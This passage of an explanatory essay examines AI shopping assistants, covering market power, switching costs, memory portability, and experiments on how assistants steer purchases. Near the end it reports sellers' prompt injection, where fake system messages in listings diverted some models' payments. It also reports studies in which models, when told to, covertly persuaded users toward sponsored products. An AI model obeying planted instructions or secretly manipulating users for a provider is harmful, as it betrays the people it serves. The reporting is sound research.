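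The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems. It rejected the separate charge that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and it threw out the lower court's order to split the company in two. Microsoft objected that nobody had shown that Navigator or Java would have ended the monopoly. The judges replied that nobody could reconstruct what would have happened, and that the government didn't have to. The government only had to show that both products were early threats and that suppressing such threats could reasonably help a monopoly survive.

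The Microsoft case suggests that a new layer can disperse power, but the evidence is incomplete because Microsoft interfered before anyone could find out. The trial judge found too little evidence that Netscape's browser and Java would already have brought real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. Microsoft's lawyer did tell the appeals court that Netscape was "clearly a potentially lethal competitor to Windows" by the middle of 1995. That admission helped the other side, but it also suited Microsoft, which wanted its position to look fragile. Microsoft's conduct is better evidence, since a company rarely goes to such trouble over a harmless product.

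Food delivery has a similar loop. Diners open the app with the most restaurants, and restaurants join the app with the most diners. A new company with 40 restaurants in one neighbourhood struggles because hardly anyone will install its app. But if an assistant checked every delivery service for each order, the newcomer would get the order whenever it had the best offer, even from people who had never heard of it. Navigator needed developers to write new programs, whereas an assistant can use existing websites as they are, if their owners allow it. The middleware argument has already returned to court in *X Corp. v. Apple*, where the plaintiffs apply it to the boundary between an AI assistant and the operating system, according to Bona Law's *Apple, AI, and the Fight for Consumer Choice*.

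### A new intermediary in place of the old one

Much everyday software, including email and word processing, eventually moved into the browser, so the choice of operating system mattered less and Windows lost some of its power. But another very large company took over part of its position. Google gained a great deal from the shift, and its Chrome is now the most widely used browser. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) questions whether AI markets will follow the path of earlier platforms, and one example can't settle that question.

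There is reason to expect the same pattern with assistants, because an assistant that checks every delivery service also decides which one gets the order, whereas Navigator opened whatever page its user asked for. Lin and colleagues expect assistants to become gatekeepers, and warn against assuming that either platforms or agent providers represent users. Even Marro and Torr accept that lock-in may move from the API to the model and the software around it. Their main safeguard is open-source agents that people can inspect.

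An intermediary between agents could also profit without customers ever noticing. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) models a company that carries bids to a seller and sells one bidder the exclusive right to decide which bids get through. Suppose a hotel auctions its last room with a minimum price of €70, and the winner pays the amount of the second-highest bid. One guest would pay up to €120 and another up to €110, so the hotel should receive €110, but it receives only €70 if just one bid arrives. Being the only bidder is worth €50 to the first guest and €40 to the second. If the intermediary auctions that privilege by the same rule, the first guest wins it for €40. The guest still pays €110 in total, but €40 of it now goes to the intermediary. The hotel could raise its minimum price, but then the room might stay empty.

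An assistant with access to everything on sale doesn't always weaken a platform either. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that carries some products and an assistant that also finds the others. With one selection of products on the platform, the assistant always left shoppers better off overall and the platform worse off. With a different selection, one possible outcome left shoppers worse off overall and the platform better off, while in another both gained overall, although some shoppers lost. Firms adjust their prices once an assistant changes which products people consider, so better information doesn't guarantee shoppers a better deal.

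### Refunds, deliveries and trust

Platforms also provide services that agents cannot replace by talking to each other. Someone has to store and deliver the goods, check that the seller exists, and refund the customer when the wrong item arrives. Rothschild and colleagues mention travel insurance, dispute resolution and compliance with regulations. *The Agentic Economy* therefore also includes a weaker prediction that platforms will survive but have to compete harder and earn less, because assistants can compare them so easily.

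*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reaches a similar view of publishers and record labels, which also finance work and bear the risk that nobody buys it. Agents could take over some of an intermediary's functions but not others, so it would have to justify its margins "function by function". For example, a travel site might keep €18 of each booking: €10 for finding the guest, €3 for handling the payment and €5 for refunds and support. If assistants could find guests for €2, the site could justify only about €8. But if the site sells these services only as a package and nobody else offers payment handling and support, hotels will have to keep paying for the whole package.

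OpenAI has already tried to have its assistant take over one more of these functions. Its Instant Checkout, launched in 2025, let people pay shops inside ChatGPT, while the shops still handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who complete a purchase, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website. This comparison may overstate the website's advantage, since people who clicked through could have been keener to buy. OpenAI gave checkout back to the shops and said that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted, in a post that MediaPost quotes.

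Walmart then put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Customers log in with their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's system, according to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) reports that Amazon takes 59% of AI-assisted purchases and that its share is growing. Some of those shoppers may have used Amazon's own assistant, so the figure doesn't show that outside assistants send people to Amazon. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already drawing customers away from the largest marketplace.

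OpenAI is still pursuing payments. On November 13, 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay by card after the user approves the seller, the items and the total, as InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) reports. If an assistant also guaranteed refunds and screened out dishonest sellers, people could buy more safely from unfamiliar shops. That would help small shops sell without Amazon, but it would also put the assistant's owner in a position very like Amazon's.

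### Whether switching would keep the new intermediary honest

Suppose hotels add each assistant's commission to the price of a €100 room. One assistant charges €15 and another €5, so the same room costs €115 through the first and €105 through the second. If changing assistants takes a minute, the first will have to cut its commission or lose customers. Easy switching would protect both hotels and guests from high commissions, but only if guests see both prices and hotels don't charge the same price through every assistant.

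There may also be fewer independent assistants than there appear. Some, such as Perplexity's, can run on models from companies that have assistants of their own, so a user who left a big company's assistant for a small one might still depend on the big company's model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* warns that these companies could degrade or deny service to rivals that use their models, and that US antitrust law is unlikely to prevent it.

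Rothschild and colleagues expect low switching costs, but mostly for moving between the services an assistant uses. An assistant that has a traveller's passport details, seat preferences and past bookings can switch her from Expedia to a competitor without asking her anything. But if she changes assistants, she may have to explain all of it again, like the woman with the tax preparer.

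## What makes it hard to leave an assistant?

Someone who changes assistants loses things that took time to build, such as a year of saved preferences or working links to other accounts. If this switching cost is larger than the gain from a better rival, the user is *locked in*, and it makes sense to stay with the worse product. The economist Paul Klemperer set out the theory in 1987.

### How much worse a provider can afford to be

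Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $5 a month more to a user than her current one, or $60 over a year. Giving the rival the information her current assistant has stored would take her six hours, and she values her time at $20 an hour. Switching would therefore cost her $120, so she stays. If an import tool cuts the work to two hours, switching costs only $40, and she leaves.

In general, she moves only if *g* × *T* > *S*, where *g* is the rival's advantage per month, *T* is the number of months she expects to benefit and *S* is the switching cost. Her provider can therefore be up to *S*/*T* a month worse than the rival without losing her. Over 12 months, that is $10 a month if moving costs $120, and $3.33 if it costs $40. The provider could use this margin to raise its price, show advertisements or send her orders to whichever shop pays it most.

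The answer depends heavily on *T*. If she expected to keep the rival for three years, it would be worth $180 and she would leave even without the import tool. If she thought a third assistant would overtake both within six months, it would be worth only $30 and she would stay even with the tool. ICLE sees the rapid pace of model releases as a sign of intense rivalry. Each release gives people a new reason to move, but it also shortens the time they benefit from any one move.

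A rival can also cover the cost of switching. In the $120 case, a sign-up discount of a little over $60 would win her. In Klemperer's models, companies offer this sort of bargain and then raise prices once the customer has settled in. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer surveyed the research in 2007 and found that the early bargains can make up for the later overcharging, but that lock-in more often weakens competition. The main assistants all have a free version, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). That is good for users now, but it is little guide to what they will pay in five years, because companies that expect lock-in have a reason to be generous early.

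### What the assistant remembers

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes an AI system's memory of a person as selected notes that the system reads. When a user asks for "my usual", the software finds the relevant notes it has stored about them and passes these to the model with the request. The model itself hasn't changed, so a rival with the same notes could in principle do about as well.

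Some of these notes are easy to move. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compares the ways people can tell an assistant about themselves. One is a standing instruction, which the user writes once and which applies to every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, which a user can copy into another product in a minute. A project, a folder with its own files and instructions, takes longer to move, but the user at least knows what is in it.

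The memory an assistant builds up by itself is harder to move, because the user didn't write it and may not know what it contains. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) points out that companies know where chat histories are and can put them into a clean format, while the data that customizes an agent is richer and much less clearly defined. An agent that has booked thirty trips might have notes, spread over several systems, on which suggestions the traveller rejected.

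People in the industry believe that memory keeps users from switching assistants. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* names saved memory and chat history as a reason to stick with one chatbot. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) writes for Google that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". This is plausible, but neither source measured it, and Google was launching a product to solve the problem. The loss must also vary widely between users, since someone who mostly asks for recipes could switch and hardly notice.

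Memory also makes it less attractive to use two assistants side by side. If a traveller splits her trips evenly between them, each learns half as much about her and predicts her preferences less accurately. If a sore knee means she no longer wants a room on the fourth floor, she has to tell both assistants.

Leaving an assistant is easier than leaving a social network in one respect, because the user doesn't leave friends behind. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) compares the two and notes that people stayed on social media partly because everyone they knew was there. Assistant users are held mostly by information about themselves, which they can copy without anyone else's cooperation if they can access it.

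### Moving the notes to a rival

Google introduced a tool for moving to Gemini from other AI platforms in March 2026, and Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting it in November. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains the tool's two parts step by step.

To move memory, the user copies a prompt from Gemini and pastes it into the old assistant, which writes a summary of the information it has saved about them. They paste the summary into Gemini, which stores the details for later chats. To move past conversations, they download their history from ChatGPT or Claude as a ZIP file and upload it to Gemini. Each file can be up to 5 GB, and the process can take a day. Afterwards they can search and continue the old conversations in Gemini.

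Anthropic offered a memory import for Claude before Google did, Meta accepts chat files from other services, and most major chatbots let people download their conversations. In *換AI不用重教一次！*, 蘇 (2026) describes how to move memory, chats and skills (reusable instructions for a task) between ChatGPT and Claude in both directions, with limits that depend on the plan, device and account. In *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, Shanklin (2026) says that moving from ChatGPT to Claude is simple if you know where to look.

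These tools probably cut the time it takes most people to leave a chatbot to an hour or two, but they help less with leaving an agent. A pasted summary contains facts such as a sibling's name or a favourite neighbourhood, but the old assistant may have left some out, and the user has no complete list to check it against. The summary also can't transfer permission to read a mailbox or charge a card, because the user gave that permission to a particular company.

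Moving an entire chat history to a new assistant gives a second company the user's private conversations. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models. A person who once asked a chatbot about a lump in their breast may not want another company to hold that conversation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, built a tool called Selective Memory to help users leave such conversations out. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer, flags conversations that look sensitive, and lets the user remove or redact them before uploading the rest. The tool relies on simple keyword and pattern rules and requires the user to install the programming language Python, so it is more a demonstration for AI companies than something most people will use.

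Easy switching helps a company attract users but also makes it easier for them to leave, so the company with the biggest assistant has the most to lose. Interoperable Context (2026), a letter signed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion, says that people should be able to move documents, instructions and skills from one AI tool to another. But it accepts that users and platforms may expect memories and conversation histories to stay private within one product. There are legitimate privacy reasons for that exception, but it also covers much of what a ChatGPT user would have to rebuild in another assistant.

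### What the law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a format that software can read, and to have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this right covers data people typed in and data the service observed about them, but not data it inferred or generated. For example, a user who tells an assistant that she is allergic to nuts has a right to take that message with her, but she may not have a right to take the assistant's conclusion, based on her orders, that she is careful with money. The GDPR doesn't oblige the new company to accept the file.

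Import tools go further than portability law in one way, because the old assistant's summary can include what it inferred about the user. But the tools are voluntary, so a company can withdraw them at any time. When Google launched its import tool, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where people have a legal right to portability.

The DMA is stricter. A designated gatekeeper must give users, and any company they authorize, free, continuous and real-time access to the data they provide or generate on a designated service. Continuous access could keep a second assistant as well informed as the first, whereas a one-off download soon goes out of date. But the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a user can invoke it for her Google searches but not for an undesignated chatbot.

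The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals mainly with data from connected devices and with switching between cloud services. It requires cloud providers to let customers leave with their data, and from January 2027 it bans charges for doing so. It might cover an assistant that a firm buys as an online service, but its use to someone with a personal subscription is much less certain.

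In practice, portability lags behind all three laws. Sending personal data directly from one AI service to another "typically remains a work in progress", according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault (2026) blame tools that are hard to use, incompatible formats and a lack of trust between services. The Data Transfer Initiative has written a common format for exported AI conversations, which would help with compatibility. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue, more fundamentally, that the legal idea of portability still serves the companies that hold the data more than the people it describes.

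### Accounts and routines

An assistant that runs errands needs access to the user's other accounts, and she has to grant that access again when she switches assistants. For each account, she logs in, reads a consent screen and approves it. At three minutes each, twelve accounts would take 36 minutes, or $12 of her time at $20 an hour. This is a nuisance but will rarely decide whether she stays. She should also cancel the old assistant's access, which is easy to forget.

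Switching is harder if the new assistant charges for connections, and Vonk finds that free and paid plans differ most sharply on this point. It is harder still if a company refuses the new assistant access to a phone's functions or to a website, because the user can't fix that by spending more time.

Routines take more work to move. A freelancer might have an assistant that collects her hours every Friday, writes the invoices and chases late payers after ten days. If the routine is a set of written instructions, she can copy them to another assistant. But a different model may follow them differently, so she'll want to watch it send a few invoices before letting it run unsupervised. An office where eight people rely on a shared routine has to retrain all eight.

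Users can't export the trust they have built up in an assistant. After a year, they know that it handles train tickets well and makes mistakes with time zones, so they know what to check. With a new one they have to check everything. If the user in the first example spent an extra ten minutes a week on this for six weeks, she would lose an hour, worth $20. Adding the $40 for re-teaching brings the total to $60, which is what the rival is worth to her over a year, so she no longer has a reason to leave.

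### Habit and defaults in web search

People don't always compare what they would lose by switching with what they would gain, or think about switching at all. The best evidence comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), 2,354 desktop internet users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the experiment until two months after. At the start, 96% of them searched mostly on Google.

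Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three other groups. One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it. The researchers offered another group $10 to change their default for two days, and did not remind them to change it back afterward. In the last group, they offered most people $10 to change for two weeks, after which those people had to choose a default. Google users responded as follows.

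| What Google users had to do | How many went to Bing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default, without payment | 1.2% | |
| Use Bing for two weeks for $10, then choose | 58% | 33% of them chose to keep Bing |
| Change the default to Bing for two days for $10 | 81% | Bing's share among them was 66% after one week and 46% after two months |

Only 1.2% of people asked to choose a search engine without trying Bing first chose Bing. Of those offered two weeks with Bing, 58% accepted and a third of that group then chose it, or about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Of the people who actively kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. They had stayed with Google partly because they underestimated Bing without having used it.

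The two-day offer shows that some people keep a default because they aren't paying attention. Among those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to. From the full results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and that switching costs in search are negligible.

They also find that most people prefer Google. If every user paid attention, could switch without effort and judged both products correctly, Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three-quarters of the market. The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were richer and better educated than Americans in general, and because they take surveys for money, they may respond more than others to a $10 offer. Three of the five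 researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google.

The findings on attention and beliefs probably carry over to an assistant with a year of notes, but the finding that switching costs are negligible doesn't, because a search engine stores little that its users would miss. An import tool makes leaving easier, but it doesn't make anyone consider leaving. In the example with the $40 import, a user who wrongly thought the rival was worth only $2 a month more would value the switch at $24 a year and stay. People who already use several chatbots are less likely to make this mistake because they have tried the alternatives.

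The results also matter for regulators who hope that a choice screen will weaken the advantage of being the default. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, the DMA can require the owner of an operating system to show users a choice of assistants, if the Commission has designated the owner's own assistant in a relevant category. In the simulations by Allcott and colleagues, a choice screen on a newly installed Chrome browser raised Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere raised it by 39 points but left consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many stayed with a search engine they disliked. Starting everyone on Bing and showing the choice screen later cut Google's share by 15 points and left consumers about as well off as before. The equivalent for assistants would be a free trial of a rival before the choice screen appears.

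### The provider's other products

Sanglaji explains that Gemini can, with a person's permission, use their Gmail, Photos and Search history in its answers. It might, for example, build an itinerary for Barcelona around the neighbourhood the user chose in an earlier chat. Someone who leaves Gemini keeps her Gmail account and photos but loses an assistant that works well with them. How much she loses depends on what Google lets other assistants do.

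Colville's counts of Google and Microsoft products come from an Open Markets Institute chart that covers five companies and their assistants. The chart sorts products by whether they steer people towards the company's own services, share data or functions with its assistant, do both, or do neither. The totals therefore don't measure how much harder the products make it to leave each assistant. For example, Google Maps and Gmail matter a lot to an assistant that plans trips, while the operating system for Google's televisions probably matters less.

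A rival can copy some of this by connecting to the same accounts, as Perplexity does with Gmail and Google Drive. It can't easily copy years of search history, although the DMA gives users in the EU a way to transfer theirs. It also can't add its own button to Chrome or Word. But owning popular products doesn't make up for a weak assistant. Apple has hundreds of millions of iPhones in use and, as Colville observes, is still struggling to make its assistant, Siri, workable.

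### How often people move

The French competition authority found that many people use more than one chatbot. Large numbers of people have also been able to leave ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* reports that a movement called QuitChatGPT led many to switch in early 2026, and that Claude reached the top of Apple's app store.

Claude's place at the top of an app store reflects a burst of downloads. It doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT, since somebody who installs Claude may keep both apps. ChatGPT's own app passed a billion monthly users in May, a couple of months after that burst. Chatbot downloads are also little guide to how easily people would leave an agent that has their card number and calendar. These agents are so new that few people have had time to build up anything they would hate to lose. The share of people who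 still switch after a year of letting an agent run their errands would be a better measure.

### Depending on assistants in general

Users may be locked in, meaning that it is hard or expensive to switch to another assistant, or dependent, meaning that it is hard to manage without any assistant. A perfect import tool wouldn't make a user less dependent, because she would depend on the next assistant just as much.

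People who rely on an assistant can lose the skill to do the task themselves. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics, but a drop of six percentage points among specialists is worrying.

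Anyone who forgets how to use a delivery app can relearn it in a few minutes. Skills that involve judgment, such as comparing insurance policies or noticing an unfair clause in a lease, take much longer to recover, and a teenager who has always left such tasks to an assistant may never learn them. The danger for these everyday tasks is a reasonable inference from studies of very different work, such as colonoscopy.

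Leaving an assistant also becomes harder if the old way of doing a task disappears. Banks closed branches as customers moved online, even though some people still wanted to speak to a cashier. If nearly all of a restaurant's bookings came from agents, its owner might likewise stop maintaining the booking page, which would affect even people who had never used an assistant. This is speculation at present, since agents place so few orders that no business could afford to drop its ordinary customers. Agents that work through screen automation also need the page, which gives its owner a reason to keep it.

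Assistants do have outages. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. A second assistant is a poor backup if it relies on the same network or underlying model as the first. For now, an outage delays most people by a few minutes, because they can open the delivery app and order dinner themselves. It would be far more serious for someone who had let an assistant handle their medication orders for years and no longer knew which pharmacy it used.

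## Do assistants steer what people choose?

An assistant provider whose users rarely leave could send their orders to whichever business pays it most. An assistant might book a poor hotel because its provider instructed it to favour that hotel, because the model has a quirk such as picking whatever it reads first, or because the hotel wrote its web page to appeal to AI models. Better models could lose these quirks and resist sellers' tricks, but they would also be better at persuading people on a provider's behalf. Experiments have produced all of these problems, but they have not shown that any major provider secretly sells its recommendations.

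### Position, labels and brands

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models buy from an imitation online shop. Each page showed eight versions of one product, such as a stapler or a fitness watch, in two rows of four. The researchers gave the model a screenshot and told it to choose something good for a typical person. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the products, varying prices and ratings, and attaching labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. Because the labels were random, differences in product quality can't explain their effects.

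They then gave every product *j* a score *U*<sub>j</sub>, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and labels. The probability that the model chooses product *j* is

e<sup>*U*<sub>j</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*U*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*U*<sub>8</sub></sup>).

Adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e<sup>*b*</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. A product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises those odds to 2.89 to 9, which is a probability of about 24%. The table gives the effect of both labels on such a product and the price increase that "Overall Pick" would offset.

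| Model | Chosen with "Sponsored" | Chosen with "Overall Pick" | Price increase "Overall Pick" offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

The models slightly penalized products labeled as ads but strongly favored products the shop endorsed. This gives the shop power, since it decides which products to endorse. A marketplace that lost advertising income because assistants ignored its ads could start selling endorsements instead.

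A product's position on the page also mattered a lot. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Claude preferred the two middle columns. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a screenshot. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top. The change seems accidental, since Google had no obvious reason to plan it, but it would still have moved sales from some sellers to others.

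The shop was much simpler than a real one, with no product pages and a shopper who had expressed no preferences. When the researchers told the models to prioritize price, the endorsement affected their choices less, although some position bias remained. An assistant that has been given its user's preferences therefore has less room for arbitrary choices.

The models are also from 2025, and later results are mixed. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that AI agents look through more listings than people do and that a low rank has less effect on whether they inspect a product. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. Extra reasoning costs the provider money, so free assistants may well keep this bias longest. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures each marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, still found a strong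 bias towards the first option in October 2026.

Famous brands have an advantage too. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products, whose quality is hard to judge before buying. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A person might sensibly do the same. But people differ in which brands they know and how adventurous they feel, so a new brand can usually find some customers. If a few models made everyone's choices, it might find none; some staplers in the imitation shop were never chosen.

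### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated the kind of market imagined in *The Agentic Economy*, where customers' assistants deal directly with businesses' agents. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and several worked on both papers. The larger version of the simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as empanadas and free parking. The customer's assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

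The researchers scored each purchase as *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is what the customer would pay to have the request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the average meal costs $20, *V* is $40, so buying the right meal for $18 scores $40 − $18 = $22, while buying the wrong one for $12 scores −$12.

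When the researchers gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with ordinary search. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they had found, which weakens the hope that an assistant will ask 200 hotels and compare the replies.

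The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 did this least often, but it still took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. This does no harm if the later offers are no better. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain the damage from longer lists, because an assistant that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first.

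The order of the search results hardly affected GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although GPT-4.1 had shown a strong position bias in the imitation shop. A model can be biased in one setting and not in another, so a provider would need to test its assistant in the product people use.

A provider that knew about the first-offer bias could also exploit it by passing on a partner's offers a second before everyone else's. The partner would win many more sales, even if the provider never instructed the model to favour it. Bansal and colleagues did not test this. Their market had invented businesses and customers, and no agent in it could learn from a bad purchase.

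### Sellers who write for machines

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by adapting to AI shoppers. They showed a model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The average gain in market share ranged from 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 to 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points. This is ordinary marketing aimed at AI shoppers, and it could help buyers if it led to clearer descriptions.

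Other methods are plainly dishonest. In the simulated market, restaurants claimed fake Michelin listings, invented reviews and warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Some used *prompt injection*, which hides instructions to the model in ordinary text. A restaurant's description might end with a fake system message telling every assistant to choose it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that even highly capable models could be misled when researchers planted persuasive but irrelevant phrases in the descriptions of worse options.

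Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that the way an assistant describes its user can also reveal information to sellers. If an assistant tells a wedding venue that the couple "want everything to be perfect", the venue might reasonably guess that they won't haggle.

None of this benefits the assistant's owner directly. The owner has good reason to prevent it, because people will stop trusting an assistant that is misled by fake reviews.

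### What ChatGPT and Gemini read before recommending

In May 2026, the French competition authority tested ChatGPT and Gemini with 350 questions from imaginary shoppers about electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. For electronics and appliances, it also asked 200 follow-up questions about prices at French shops. It recorded which websites each assistant consulted and, for ChatGPT, which ones the answers cited.

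ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions but cited it in only two answers. It also consulted Reddit for 171 of the 200 follow-up questions, or about 86%, and never cited it. (The authority gives this figure as 49%, apparently because it divided by 350 instead of 200.) Users who checked every cited source would therefore rarely have learned that Reddit was involved. ChatGPT may not have relied on the pages it consulted, but sellers who want to influence it now have an obvious place to plant praise for their products.

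Gemini used different sources, consulting YouTube most often for the opening questions and the price-comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-ups. The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that the choice of assistant strongly affects the sources and therefore the answer. One reason is that ChatGPT often turned French questions into English searches, which brought up more English-language websites. A French shop could lose customers this way even if no one intended it.

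The test did not measure whether either assistant recommended good products or whether payment influenced the recommendations. The authority used the two assistants' APIs, which may behave differently from the consumer apps, and warned that the results have no statistical significance.

The results offer at most hints of self-preferencing or other commercial influence. Google owns both Gemini and YouTube, and Gemini consulted YouTube for 68 of the opening questions, while ChatGPT did so for 30. But YouTube has many product reviews, and Gemini rarely used it once the shopper asked about prices, when more money was at stake. ChatGPT's heavy use of Reddit may be related to a 2024 agreement that gives OpenAI access to Reddit's data.

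A better test would be to ask several companies' models the same question and check whether each one rates its own maker more highly than the others do. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for this bias, but it covers recommendations of AI models, not of shops or hotels. Even a clear difference would not establish the cause, because a company could have trained its model to promote its products, or the training data could have contained more about them.

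### When the provider takes a side

Researchers can imitate a provider's commercial influence by adding sales instructions to the hidden text that tells an assistant how to behave. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to choose between two flights, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The marketing company Goodie points out that the instruction to favour the sponsor was only a soft suggestion. In another test, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time when the user was already buying something else.

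These models roughly followed their instructions, so the results measure obedience to the provider more than any bias of their own. The large differences between models suggest that training can make an assistant more protective of its user. But a provider that wanted to steer people could also use training to remove that protection.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

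Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which ones. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no favouritism.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
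| Chat, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on people, whatever its effect on AI shoppers, but persuasion nearly tripled sales of those books compared with the search page. The warning and labels reduced this effect by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance, which casts doubt on the idea that disclosure alone will protect people. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, so a provider that wanted to avoid detection would lose some sales. But the version with hidden persuasion still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search page, and only about 15% of the people who used it noticed any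 favouritism.

Salvi and colleagues found less evidence that people were worse off. They had chosen which books to sponsor at random, so the sponsored ones were no worse on average than the rest. When they offered participants $1 in place of the book, a similar share of every group kept the book, between 30% and 39%. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer people kept theirs in the groups that had faced persuasion. Redirecting someone to a different free novel is also much easier than getting them to pay an extra $300 for a flight. But with persuasion, the publishers of the other books would still have lost half of the readers they had with the search page, and competition authorities worry about that kind of power over sellers.

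### Steering with a question

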